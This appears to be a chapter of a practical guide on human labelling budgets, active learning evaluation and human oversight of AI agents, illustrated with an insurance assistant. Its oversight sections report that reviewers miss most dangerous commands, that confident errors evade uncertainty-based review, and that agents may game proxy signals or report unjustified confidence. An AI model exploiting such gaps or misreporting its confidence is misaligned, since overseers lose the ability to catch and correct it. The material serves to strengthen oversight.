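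The theorem assumes that verdicts are yes-or-no, that people judge a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of each question. For prediction-powered inference, the limit also holds when the judge gives probabilities. A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, each human label can be worth up to four. The savings could be larger still if checking an answer is much easier than writing one. The limit also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

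In tests with models from 2024 and earlier, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Both judges and the systems they judge have improved since then, but the theorem depends only on how the two compare.

### Selection and the factor of two

The proof assumes a random sample, so active selection can exceed the limit. Suppose all the AI annotator's mistakes are in answers about the exclusion clause, which make up 10% of the pool. Of these exclusion answers, 20% are misleading, and the AI flags half of all exclusion answers whether or not they are misleading. If the company knew this, it could accept the AI's verdicts on everything else and have reviewers judge only exclusion answers. The variance would be 0.1² × 0.16/n, or 0.0016/n. Random labels without the AI would give 0.0475/n, so each label on an exclusion answer would replace about 30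 random ones.

But the company would need labels to find this out. Suppose it labels 300 exclusion answers and 300 others, and finds no AI mistakes among the others. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.23 points. Yet a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes even if the AI is wrong on 1% of all non-exclusion answers, which would be 0.9% of the whole pool. The calculated interval could therefore be much too narrow. The large-sample guarantee doesn't help until the sample is big enough to include some of the rare mistakes.

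Real judges also seldom have such convenient weaknesses. Dorner and colleagues looked separately at the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where a judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain from its verdicts stayed below a factor of two in every subject. Grouping by subject can reduce the variance further, but that reduction doesn't require a judge.

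*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies how much random sampling is needed to rank language models when human comparisons are chosen adaptively. A more accurate AI judge reduces the amount, but never to zero.

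## Tests of whether selection has worked

Once the insurance company has trained its classifier on 6,000 chosen answers, it can use a random sample to measure the classifier's accuracy. That measurement can't show whether selection helped, because 6,000 random labels might have worked just as well. Researchers usually test this by simulation. They hide the labels in a labelled dataset and reveal only those for the examples each method selects. They then plot accuracy against the number of labels, which gives a learning curve for each method.

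### The winner depends on the standard

Suppose the company ran such a simulation on old answers, comparing random selection, uncertainty sampling, and a coverage method that picks typical answers. The figures below are invented, and the best in each row is in bold. The accuracies are close together because a classifier that labeled every answer as sound would be right 95% of the time.

| Standard | Random | Uncertainty | Coverage |
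|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 1,500 labels | 95.6% | 95.2% | **96.2%** |
| Accuracy after 3,000 labels | 96.4% | 96.4% | **96.8%** |
| Accuracy after 4,500 labels | 96.8% | **97.2%** | 97.0% |
| Accuracy after 6,000 labels | 97.0% | **97.6%** | 97.2% |
| Average of these four | 96.45% | 96.6% | **96.8%** |
| Labels needed for 96.8% accuracy | 4,500 | 3,750 | **3,000** |
| Total cost of reaching 96.8% | **$3,600** | $5,250 | $3,900 |
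| Final accuracy on business policies, the worst group | **94%** | 91% | 93% |
| Final cost of mistakes per 10,000 answers | $372 | $404 | **$313** |

The average is a simple version of the area under the learning curve, another common standard. The total cost assumes that annotators earn $12 an hour and take four minutes per answer, or five for the harder examples that uncertainty sampling picks. Both selection methods also cost $1,500 for setup, computing and waiting between rounds.

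The last row measures the quality of the company's decisions. The company withholds every answer that the classifier flags, and it loses $2 for each misleading answer the classifier misses and 10 cents for each sound answer it flags. Uncertainty sampling leads to the fewest mistakes, 240 per 10,000 answers, but 200 of them are missed misleading answers. The coverage method leads to 280 mistakes, but only 150 of them are misses.

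The number of labels saved also depends on the target accuracy. Uncertainty sampling and random selection both need 3,000 labels to reach 96.4% accuracy. To reach 97.0%, uncertainty sampling needs 4,125 labels and random selection needs 6,000, a saving of 31%. Reporting only the second comparison would give too favourable a picture of uncertainty sampling.

Gonsior and colleagues found that the ranking of real methods can change greatly with the summary of the learning curve used. They recommend the average over the whole curve, which agreed well with the other summaries. The company may still prefer the final accuracy if it plans to spend its whole budget, because it will never use the early classifiers.

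### Gains that shrank on retesting

A fair comparison gives random selection the same pretrained model, the same augmentation (training on altered copies of the labelled examples) and the same care in tuning as the selection method. Researchers also need to repeat each method with several random seeds, which determine which examples are labelled first and the network's starting weights. Three studies from 2018 to 2023 tested whether the gains from selection were reliable.

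Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, simulated three selection rules with three types of classifier on four text datasets, averaging ten runs. In 75% of the combinations of classifier, dataset and number of labels, at least one rule beat random selection. But a company has to choose its rule in advance, and individual rules beat random selection in only 60.9% of the reported cases. The choice of pretrained word vectors also changed the results considerably. By contrast, selection consistently helped when the task was to find names of people, places and organisations in text.

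In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020), Munjal, Hayat and colleagues noticed that two earlier studies had reported random-selection baselines 13 points apart on the CIFAR-10 image dataset under identical settings. They trained 25 networks per method, five on each of five starting sets. No method differed significantly from random selection. The standard deviation in accuracy was 1 to 2.5 points, so a lucky run could easily make a method look successful. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 2.8 points with one run each, and 0.6 with 25 independent runs each.

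Better training mattered more than selection. When training used augmentation and averaged the network's weights over time, labelling a random 20% of the images gave 86.2% accuracy. Ordinary training gave 82.6% with a random 40% labelled. The better training also improved every selection method and made the differences between them negligible.

Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, tested selection on five image datasets with small, medium and large budgets. They tuned each classifier on its starting labels and reserved two datasets for testing methods whose settings were already fixed. Tuning alone let their classifier reach about 44% accuracy with 200 labels, where an earlier study had needed 1,000.

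Selection still helped in many of these tests, especially when some classes were rare. BADGE never did worse than random selection, but entropy and BALD sometimes did, including on one of the reserved datasets. Munjal and colleagues had found no consistent gain with rare classes, but they made only the starting labels unbalanced. In the later study the pools were unbalanced, so random selection kept yielding few examples of the rare classes.

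### Costs that simulations leave out

Even a well-tuned random baseline may be too weak if people could easily improve on it. In three-dimensional medical scans, most of the volume is background, so random patches often contain nothing of interest. *nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stronger baseline that draws patches at random but ensures that a set share contain an organ, a tumour or another target. In more than 7,500 training runs, every active learning method beat plain random selection, but none reliably beat the stronger baseline. Among these methods, entropy did best but probably required the most work from annotators, because outlining a tumour takes far longer than confirming that a patch is background. The insurance company could build a similar baseline by drawing some of its random answers from those that contain words such as "lapsed" or "excluded".

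Simulations also tend to omit validation labels from their label counts. The 2023 image study used a validation set five times as large as the starting set, so a classifier that started with 50 labels needed 300 in total. A smaller set may be enough, since Munjal and colleagues found that validating on 2% of the images worked about as well as validating on 10%. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies and found that researchers almost never counted validation labels. They call a study "budget-complete" only if it counts them.

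Counting the labels needed for validation reduces the saving in labels, because random labels can be used for both training and validation but chosen labels can't. In cross-validation, the company trains on most of its random labels, tests on the rest, and rotates until it has tested on all of them. In the table, the coverage method needs 3,000 labels where random selection needs 4,500, a saving of a third. If the company also needs 600 random labels to validate the coverage classifier, the saving falls to a fifth.

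Most simulations assume perfect annotators who judge every example equally fast. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) points out that examples hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. In an early exception, *Rule Writing or Annotation*, seven graduate students labelled sentences live and waited about three minutes for each new batch.

For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), Totakura, Singh and colleagues collected real judgments from nine or ten crowdworkers on each of 3,000 news articles, 3,000 financial complaints and 3,000 film plots. The workers' average accuracy was 74%, 79% and 57% respectively, and they declined to label 3–8% of the texts. None of the eight methods tested was consistently best. On the news articles, even the three best were not significantly better than choosing both texts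 and workers at random. Methods that collected several judgments of the same text tended to do better than methods designed to find the single best worker. But repeated judgments couldn't have helped with 89 of the news articles, because all the workers mislabelled them. Each result was an average of only three runs.

Training affects how much labelling mistakes matter, which a simulation with perfect labels can't show. When Munjal and colleagues scrambled 20% of the labels collected in each round, accuracy with 40% of the images labelled fell from 82.6% to 70.0% under ordinary training, but only from 89.7% to 85.4% under the improved training.

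### 4.6 million combinations of settings

Gonsior and colleagues ran a much larger simulation to find out why studies of active learning disagree. They combined 92 datasets, 28 implementations of selection methods, three types of classifier, six batch sizes from 1 to 100, and 100 different starting points per dataset. The resulting 4,636,800 combinations took about 3.6 million hours of processor time.

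They then checked how far the results changed with each setting:

- **Dataset:** this had a large effect, with correlations between results on different datasets as low as 30%.
- **Batch size:** very large batches ranked the methods differently from small ones.
- **Classifier:** random forests and neural networks gave similar rankings, but support vector machines, an older type of classifier, gave different ones.
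- **Software:** results from two implementations of a method called QUIRE had a correlation of only 44.5%. The software package sometimes mattered more than the method.
- **Starting labels and test split:** these made little difference once averaged over so many other settings.

Only margin-based uncertainty sampling beat random selection overall, and on most datasets the methods differed by less than 1%. Random subsets of fewer than about 2,000 combinations often produced conflicting rankings, while about 4,000 varied combinations usually reproduced the ranking from the full set. Several earlier comparisons had covered only a few hundred combinations, which helps explain why they contradicted one another.

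The grid was limited to datasets of at most 20,000 examples and did not include pretrained language models as classifiers. A method scored zero whenever it crashed or took more than five minutes a round, so a low rank may partly reflect slow or faulty software.

### One attempt and no baseline

The company can't repeat this kind of comparison on its own new answers. Training one classifier on 3,000 chosen labels and another on 3,000 random ones would use its whole budget on one run of each. If it then tested them on 600 random answers, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 0.7 points, which is larger than the gap between any two final classifiers in the table. The 2023 image study calls this the validation paradox, because finding the best selection method requires the labels that selection is supposed to save. A small trial at the start wouldn't help, since Lowell and colleagues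 found that early success didn't reliably predict later success.

The company therefore has to rely on results from other datasets. This may explain much of the hesitation about active learning that Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) report in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, a survey of 144 people who work on language technology. Most respondents did not think language models had made active learning obsolete. Of those who had experienced a shortage of labelled data, 94% agreed that it was still a limiting factor, and only 30% thought that AI-generated training data could solve the problem for their tasks.

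The survey also covered 33 recent active learning projects with human annotators. Respondents considered selection effective in 67% of them, and 28 of the 33 said they would use it again. These are impressions rather than measurements, and the survey team had personally invited 601 people who had published on active learning. The answers also date from the winter of 2024–25, before the TikTok study found that cheap AI labels could replace crowdworkers' labels for training.

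### Labels that outlive their model

Unlike a random sample, examples selected for one classifier are tailored to it and may be less useful for training its replacement. This matters because a company may keep its labels for years and replace its classifier several times. Suppose the first classifier only counts words, so it is uncertain about "your policy covers this" and "your policy does not cover this", and reviewers label hundreds of such answers. A later language model that already handles negation would learn little from those labels, and would have few examples of the cases that are difficult for it.

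Lowell and colleagues tested whether examples chosen for labeling with one type of classifier are useful for training another type. In text classification, the chosen examples beat random ones in only 37.5% of cases. In the worst case, a neural network classified 74.1% of product reviews correctly after training on random examples, but 65.2% after training on the same number of examples chosen by a committee of networks of another type. For finding names in text, the chosen examples still helped when the model changed.

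Pretraining has reduced, but not eliminated, the problem that examples selected using one model may be less useful for training another. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, found that labels transfer well between pretrained language models when both models would have selected similar examples. That similarity depended more on the selection method than on the model. However, *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that BERT and ELECTRA, two language models of similar size, could not be used interchangeably to choose examples for labelling.

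If the company already has the new model, it can check without any new labels whether both models would choose similar answers. If it doesn't know what the next model will be, the safest protection is to keep a substantial random sample among its training labels.

### When to stop

Labelling should stop when the next batch costs more than it saves. If a batch has b labels at a cost of c each, the classifier will make N predictions before the company replaces it, and each mistake costs L on average, the company should stop when

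b × c > N × L × (expected fall in the error rate).

Labeling a batch of 100 uncertain answers costs the company $100, at five minutes per answer. In the table, mistakes by the final classifier from uncertainty sampling cost $1.68 on average. If the classifier will judge 150,000 answers, a batch must cut the error rate by at least 0.04 percentage points to pay for itself. Each batch cuts it by about 0.05 points between 3,000 and 4,500 labels and by about 0.03 after that, so the company should stop at around 4,500. If the company planned to replace the classifier after 30,000 answers, a batch would have to cut the error rate by 0.2 points, and the company should stop by 1,500 labels.

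*Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) argues that a stopping rule can't be judged separately from the costs it is meant to minimise. With a realistic stopping rule, a mixture of selected and random labels was only very slightly better than random labels alone. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) says the usual rules assume every label costs the same.

The company can't measure a change of 0.05 points with a few hundred validation labels. Some stopping rules therefore use only the classifier's predictions. *Hitting the Target* (2021) compared 13 rules on nine datasets with three types of model, counting the cost of labels, the cost of mistakes and how long the model would stay in use. The best rule depended on those costs, but the "stabilizing predictions" rule reliably stopped close to the point where accuracy levelled off. It stops when successive classifiers give almost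 the same predictions on a fixed set of unlabelled examples. However, a classifier that is confidently wrong about some kind of example would also satisfy the rule.

If annotators correct a model's suggested labels, a team can track how often they change them. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a project to mark the grammar of medieval Latin. The correction rate levelled off after the fourth of nine rounds, at about the same point as the accuracy measures, and annotation time per sentence followed a similar pattern. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so they haven't shown that stopping when the correction rate levels off would work in other projects. The rate would also be harder to interpret with uncertainty sampling, because annotators might keep correcting difficult cases even while the model improved on ordinary ones.

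Few projects use a formal rule to decide when to stop labelling. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 39% stopped when the budget ran out, 30% after testing on held-out labels, and 12% by an algorithmic rule. Spending the whole budget may sometimes do harm. Totakura and colleagues found that accuracy on news articles barely changed once the classifier had its 500 correct starting labels, and they warn that further labels from imperfect annotators may even reduce it.

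### Rare classes and costly experts

Defenders of selection reply that many of the discouraging results come from balanced datasets with cheap labels. Lüth and colleagues' 2023 study supports them on rare classes, where selection often helped even with a small starting set. Critics had suggested training on both labelled and unlabelled images as a replacement for selection. This worked best on the balanced datasets that researchers had used to develop it, but helped little on the more realistic datasets, where selection did help. The main exception is medical scans, where the stronger random baseline did about as well as selection.

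Selection is also easier to justify when labels are expensive. The coverage method in the table saves 1,500 labels. At 80 cents a label for customer-service workers, that is worth $1,200, less than the $1,500 cost of using the method. At $5.73 a label for lawyers, it is worth about $8,600. The same argument applies to wildlife recordings, which only a few experts can identify. But McEwen and colleagues found that most studies in that field used already labelled datasets, and that tests in real monitoring programmes were rare.

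### Checking a claimed saving

These questions cover the most common problems:

- Is the saving in labels, hours or money, and does it include validation, computing and waiting?
- Does it hold at more than one budget or target accuracy?
- Did random selection get the same pretrained model, tuning and augmentation?
- Could a cheap rule, such as a keyword search, do as well?
- Is the gain larger than the variation between repeated runs?
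- Did the researchers fix the method's settings before testing it on new datasets?
- Did real people label the chosen examples, and how long did they take?
- What happened to accuracy on the worst group?
- Do the labels still help when a different model trains on them?

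## Spending human attention on oversight

Once the insurance company's assistant is in service, people still have to check what it does. Suppose it can now refund premiums and cancel policies as well as write answers, which makes it an agent, an AI system that takes actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term scalable oversight for the general problem of getting a system to behave well in every case when people have time to evaluate only a few. In the paper's example, an office-cleaning robot should ideally be judged by how happy the owner would be after inspecting the result for hours. Nobody can do that after every training run, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It can then score well by sweeping the mess under a rug, even though the owner would be unhappy to find it there.

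Amodei and colleagues suggested studying the problem through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The system would see its reward for only some attempts, perhaps a random 10%, but all attempts would count towards its score. It would have to learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward and when they stop doing so. Amodei and colleagues were most interested in the case where the system chooses which attempts people evaluate.

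### Paying to see the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) assign a cost to each evaluation. At every step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to incur a query cost, c, to see the reward. It tries to maximise total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus total query costs. If the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with fixed average rewards, the best plan is to query for a while and then stop for good. Once a query isn't worth its cost, it can't become worthwhile later, because the agent learns nothing more without querying and has fewer steps left in which to use the answer.

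Deciding when to stop checking is the hard part. Suppose the assistant can explain claim decisions in style A or style B. Reviewers have checked ten answers in each style and approved eight in A and six in B. If all approval rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimated rates are now 75% and 58%. One more check can't reverse that order, so a rule that looks only one check ahead would stop. But there is an 18% chance that B is better. If the assistant will write 100,000 more answers, settling on A now leads to about 1,800 more rejected answers, on average, than using whichever style is better.

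Krueger and colleagues propose calculating the cost of enough queries to change the agent's mind. If m is the estimated number of queries it would take for the second-best option to draw level, the agent keeps querying while

c × m < α × (expected loss from settling on the current favourite),

where α sets how readily it queries. Their formula puts m at 7 in this example, so at 80 cents a check the left side is $5.60. If a rejected answer costs the company $2 and α is 1, the right side is about $3,700, and reviewers should continue. With only 100 answers left to write, the right side would be $3.70, and they should stop. In simulations this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it coped better with different query costs.

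*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) explains why many standard learning methods never query the rewards. Some methods act as if their current guess about the rewards were true, and under that assumption a query has no value. Others learn by comparing returns, and an action with a query always returns less than the same action without one, by the query penalty c.

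Schulze and Evans also tested a method that simulates possible futures before it acts. It still queried far too little, because the simulated agent didn't use the answers to its queries, which made querying look worthless. With few queries, the method also had few real rewards to improve its simulations. Schulze and Evans reduced the problem by letting the simulated agent learn during each simulation.

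### The case for letting uncertainty decide

Practical systems often use a simpler rule than these. The system decides the cases it is sure about and hands the others to a person, which is called deferral. The argument for choosing those cases by the system's own uncertainty has three premises:

1. People can review only a small share of cases.
2. The system makes most of its mistakes where it is uncertain.
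3. Reviewers recognise a mistake when they see one.

If all three are true and every mistake costs the same, reviewing the most uncertain cases is a good use of the reviewers' hours.

The first premise is the safest. The company's 400 hours cover 3% of its stored answers, and an agent that acts all day produces even more to review. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use programming agents and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For example, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

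Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, at four minutes per review, that is a difference of 64 hours. The second system may have needed less review because its uncertainty better predicted its mistakes.

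### Confident mistakes

The second premise fails when a system is confident in its mistakes. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for inspection. Researchers call such mistakes unknown unknowns. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) describes a classifier that confidently labels light-furred dogs as cats, and points out that these mistakes are harmful because people put few safeguards around confident predictions.

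Reviewing more of the questions that an assistant defers may not help, for the same reason that uncertainty sampling can miss whole groups of examples. An assistant that is wrongly certain that home insurance policies cover garden walls will never defer a question about them.

A system that makes 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence should make about 50 mistakes, so one confident mistake doesn't prove that it has a blind spot. The 2018 paper therefore recommends looking for places where mistakes are more common than the confidence implies. If 100 similar answers at 95% confidence contain 30 mistakes instead of the expected five, the company has found a blind spot in its assistant.

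*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-phase search for cases where a model is confident but wrong. Software first groups cases with similar features and model confidence. People then check cases from different groups, concentrating on the groups that have already produced mistakes but still trying others. The labels have to come from outside the model because its own confidence gives no sign that these predictions are wrong.

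A search for a model's blind spots can get stuck on the first one it finds. According to *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024), Bansal and Weld addressed this by rewarding searches that cover more of the data. Attenberg and colleagues had earlier asked people to find cases that a model would get wrong, in a game-like task.

Simple rules can also catch confident mistakes. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) tested automatic checks, including one for detections that flicker, on a model that detects objects in video. The checks found mistakes at the 94th percentile of the model's confidence, which no review based on uncertainty would have reached. The insurance company could flag any answer that contradicts what the assistant told another customer with the same policy.

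### Systems that influence their own correction

The problem gets worse if the company also retrains the assistant on reviewers' verdicts. With no corrections about garden walls, the assistant keeps making the same mistake, and if the company treats every unreviewed answer as approved, retraining reinforces the mistake. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing without interruptions could also teach it to report high confidence whether or not that confidence is justified.

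Approvals can also mislead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A tool that used their past approvals to decide which questions to stop asking could drop questions they had approved out of tiredness rather than trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of a similar loop in which training on people's feedback reinforces poor oversight.

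### What reviewers miss

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large, direct test of the third premise. The experiment used Claude Code, a programming agent that asked users for permission before running commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

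Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. If a system deferred 100 such commands to these testers, they would let through about 83 early in a session and about 95 late in one.

Anthropic was testing its own product and arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people guarding their own files. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. But the rates are so low that the third premise could hold for prompts of this kind only if these problems had distorted them a great deal.

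People do better in some other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short and unwanted actions were common. Any of these could explain why the figure is so much higher than Anthropic's.

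By contrast, many approval prompts give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

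Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how many errors they catch, so oversight studies should measure the errors caught directly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed faults that passed the available tests, while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

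### Deferring to someone who tires

The usual rule in research on deferral is to hand over case x when

P(expert is right about x) ≥ P(the system's most likely label for x).

If the system's confidence is 80% and the expert is right about such cases 85% of the time, the expert decides. Most methods treat the expert's accuracy as fixed.

People's accuracy can change over a day or within a single labelling session. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 173 to 283 per 1,000 healthy scans. In a set of labelled photographs, Mou and colleagues also found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between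 the first and second halves of their sessions.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) account for tiredness when deciding whether an AI should defer a case to a human expert. Their method, FALCON, bases the decision on the current case and the number of cases the expert has already judged. The expert's accuracy first rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. Only deferred cases move the expert along the curve, one step each. FALCON learns by trial and error to maximise correct decisions while keeping the expert's number of cases between a lower and an upper limit.

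A system should look ahead when deferring cases to an expert, because each deferral also affects later cases. Suppose an expert's accuracy falls steadily from 78% to 66% over 100 cases, or by 0.12 points per case. Deferring an early case on which the AI is 76% accurate gains 2 points on that case. But if the expert will judge 50 more, deferring this one lowers accuracy by 0.12 points on each of them, or 6 points in total. The system should let the AI decide that case and save the expert for harder ones.

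On four sets of images, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over different shares of deferred cases, was 0.9 to 3 points higher than the best earlier method's. All the experts were simulated, even in what Zhang and colleagues call a real-world human study. There, they took a curve from 1997 mammogram research, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to simulated experts judging other medical images. FALCON again did best, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it with real reviewers. The simulated experts were also equally likely to err on every case, whereas real ones probably lose accuracy on hard cases first.

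Mou and colleagues' system uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers instead of assuming an accuracy curve, so it can also respond when the expert recovers after lunch. It beat standard deferral in simulations, some of which copied the accuracy curves of real annotators. However, the record includes only deferred cases for which someone later establishes the right answer.

Because of fatigue, having people review more can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability falls to 20%. An AI model's risk score determines which of 125 deliberately difficult commands go to the reviewer, whose job is to catch the dangerous ones.

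| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send | Dangerous commands missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan stresses that the pattern follows from the assumed fatigue. The exact shares would differ for real people, but any reviewer who tires quickly enough will show the same pattern.

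### Stakes as well as uncertainty

The company can rank cases by the loss that a review would prevent. A review is worth

(chance of a mistake) × (cost of the mistake) × (chance that the reviewer catches it),

minus the cost of the reviewer's time. If reviewers catch 60% of mistakes and each review costs 80 cents, three kinds of case might compare as follows:

| Case | Chance of a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Loss prevented | Net value of a review |
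|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving opening hours | 40% | $1 | $0.24 | −$0.56 |
| Explaining flood cover | 10% | $50 | $3.00 | $2.20 |
| Cancelling a policy | 2% | $2,000 | $24.00 | $23.20 |

Prioritizing review by uncertainty alone would reverse this order. Turan's simulation weighs errors in a similar way, with a penalty of 50 for letting through an action the agent should never take and 1 for interrupting someone over a safe one.

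The first factor still comes from the system, so a confident mistake would get a low score however much it cost. The company could set a minimum of 1% on that factor for any action that it can't undo. A cancellation that the assistant rates as completely safe would then still score $12 before the cost of review. People should also set the costs, since Amodei and colleagues describe judging which actions are risky as a key challenge for the agent.

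### Fewer and larger questions

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, people rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of single permission requests. These figures don't measure how often people catch dangerous actions, because most requests were probably harmless and people may reject a plan simply because they want something different. But the gap suggests that people give a plan more thought than the fortieth command in a row. The insurance company could ask a reviewer to approve the wording of a letter and the rule for who receives it, instead of approving 300 letters one by one.

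*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alternatives to approving each action, including reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and letting people redirect an agent partway through a task. Reviewing a plan protects the company only if the agent follows it. If the agent departs from the approved plan, it might still send the letter to the wrong customers.

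Asking fewer questions doesn't by itself make people more careful. A second group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't make each remaining prompt cover more. The group blocked unwanted actions at a rate about 20 percentage points lower than people who were asked to approve everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group.

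### Measuring the reviewers

The company can measure what its reviewers catch by mixing cases with known faults into their work. If they catch 60 of 100, their true rate for faults like these is probably between 50% and 70%. Reviewing 100 cases at four minutes each takes less than seven hours. Some of the cases should look sound, since people catch obvious failures far more easily. The cases should also be spread throughout the day. A few simple checks can reveal little, as the nine annotators who passed their attention checks show.

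The company can use the results to limit the length of sessions or rotate reviewers, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. It can also correct its fault counts. If reviewers catch 60% of planted faults and find 12 real ones in a sample, the sample probably contains about 20 real faults. This correction is likely to be too small, because faults the company knows how to plant are probably easier to spot than ones it has never seen.

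### Random checks and rare faults

People should review some cases drawn at random, however confident the assistant is, in order to see a fault at least once. *Choosing labels in order to measure a system* covers how to estimate an error rate from such a sample. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the main US food-assistance programme and illustrates the benefit of also reviewing cases the AI didn't flag. When people reviewed only flagged cases, reducing the AI's chance of flagging a detectable error from 100% to 60% lowered the number of jurisdictions that met their target from 21 to 17. When people also did ordinary reviews of other cases, the number fell from 27 to 25.

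If a fault occurs in a share f of cases, and reviewers always recognise it, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases, this reaches 95% when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000. In general, it takes about 3/f checks. Reviewers who recognise only some of the faults they see need proportionally more:

| Fault occurs once in | Reviewers recognise all | Reviewers recognise 60% | Reviewers recognise 13.6% |
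|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 300 checks | 500 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 cases | 3,000 | 5,000 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 cases | 30,000 | 50,000 | 220,000 |

If the company set aside a tenth of its 6,000 reviews, it would have a 95% chance of seeing any fault that occurs in at least one in 200 cases, provided its reviewers always recognise the fault. To have the same chance with a fault that occurs in one in 1,000 cases, it would need 3,000 reviews, which would take 200 hours, half its budget. Even if none of those reviews showed the fault, as many as 200 of the stored answers could still contain it.

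Random checks can't cover faults much rarer than this. Finding a fault that affects one in 10,000 answers would take 2,000 hours with perfect reviewers, and with reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers it would take more checks than there are stored answers. A targeted search takes far fewer checks. If a keyword rule selects 2% of the answers, including all the faulty ones, the fault is 50 times as common in that group and 600 checks are enough. But someone has to suspect the fault before they can write the rule. For rare faults that nobody has thought of, the company can limit the damage, for example by delaying every cancellation for a few days so that it can still be reversed if the customer complains.
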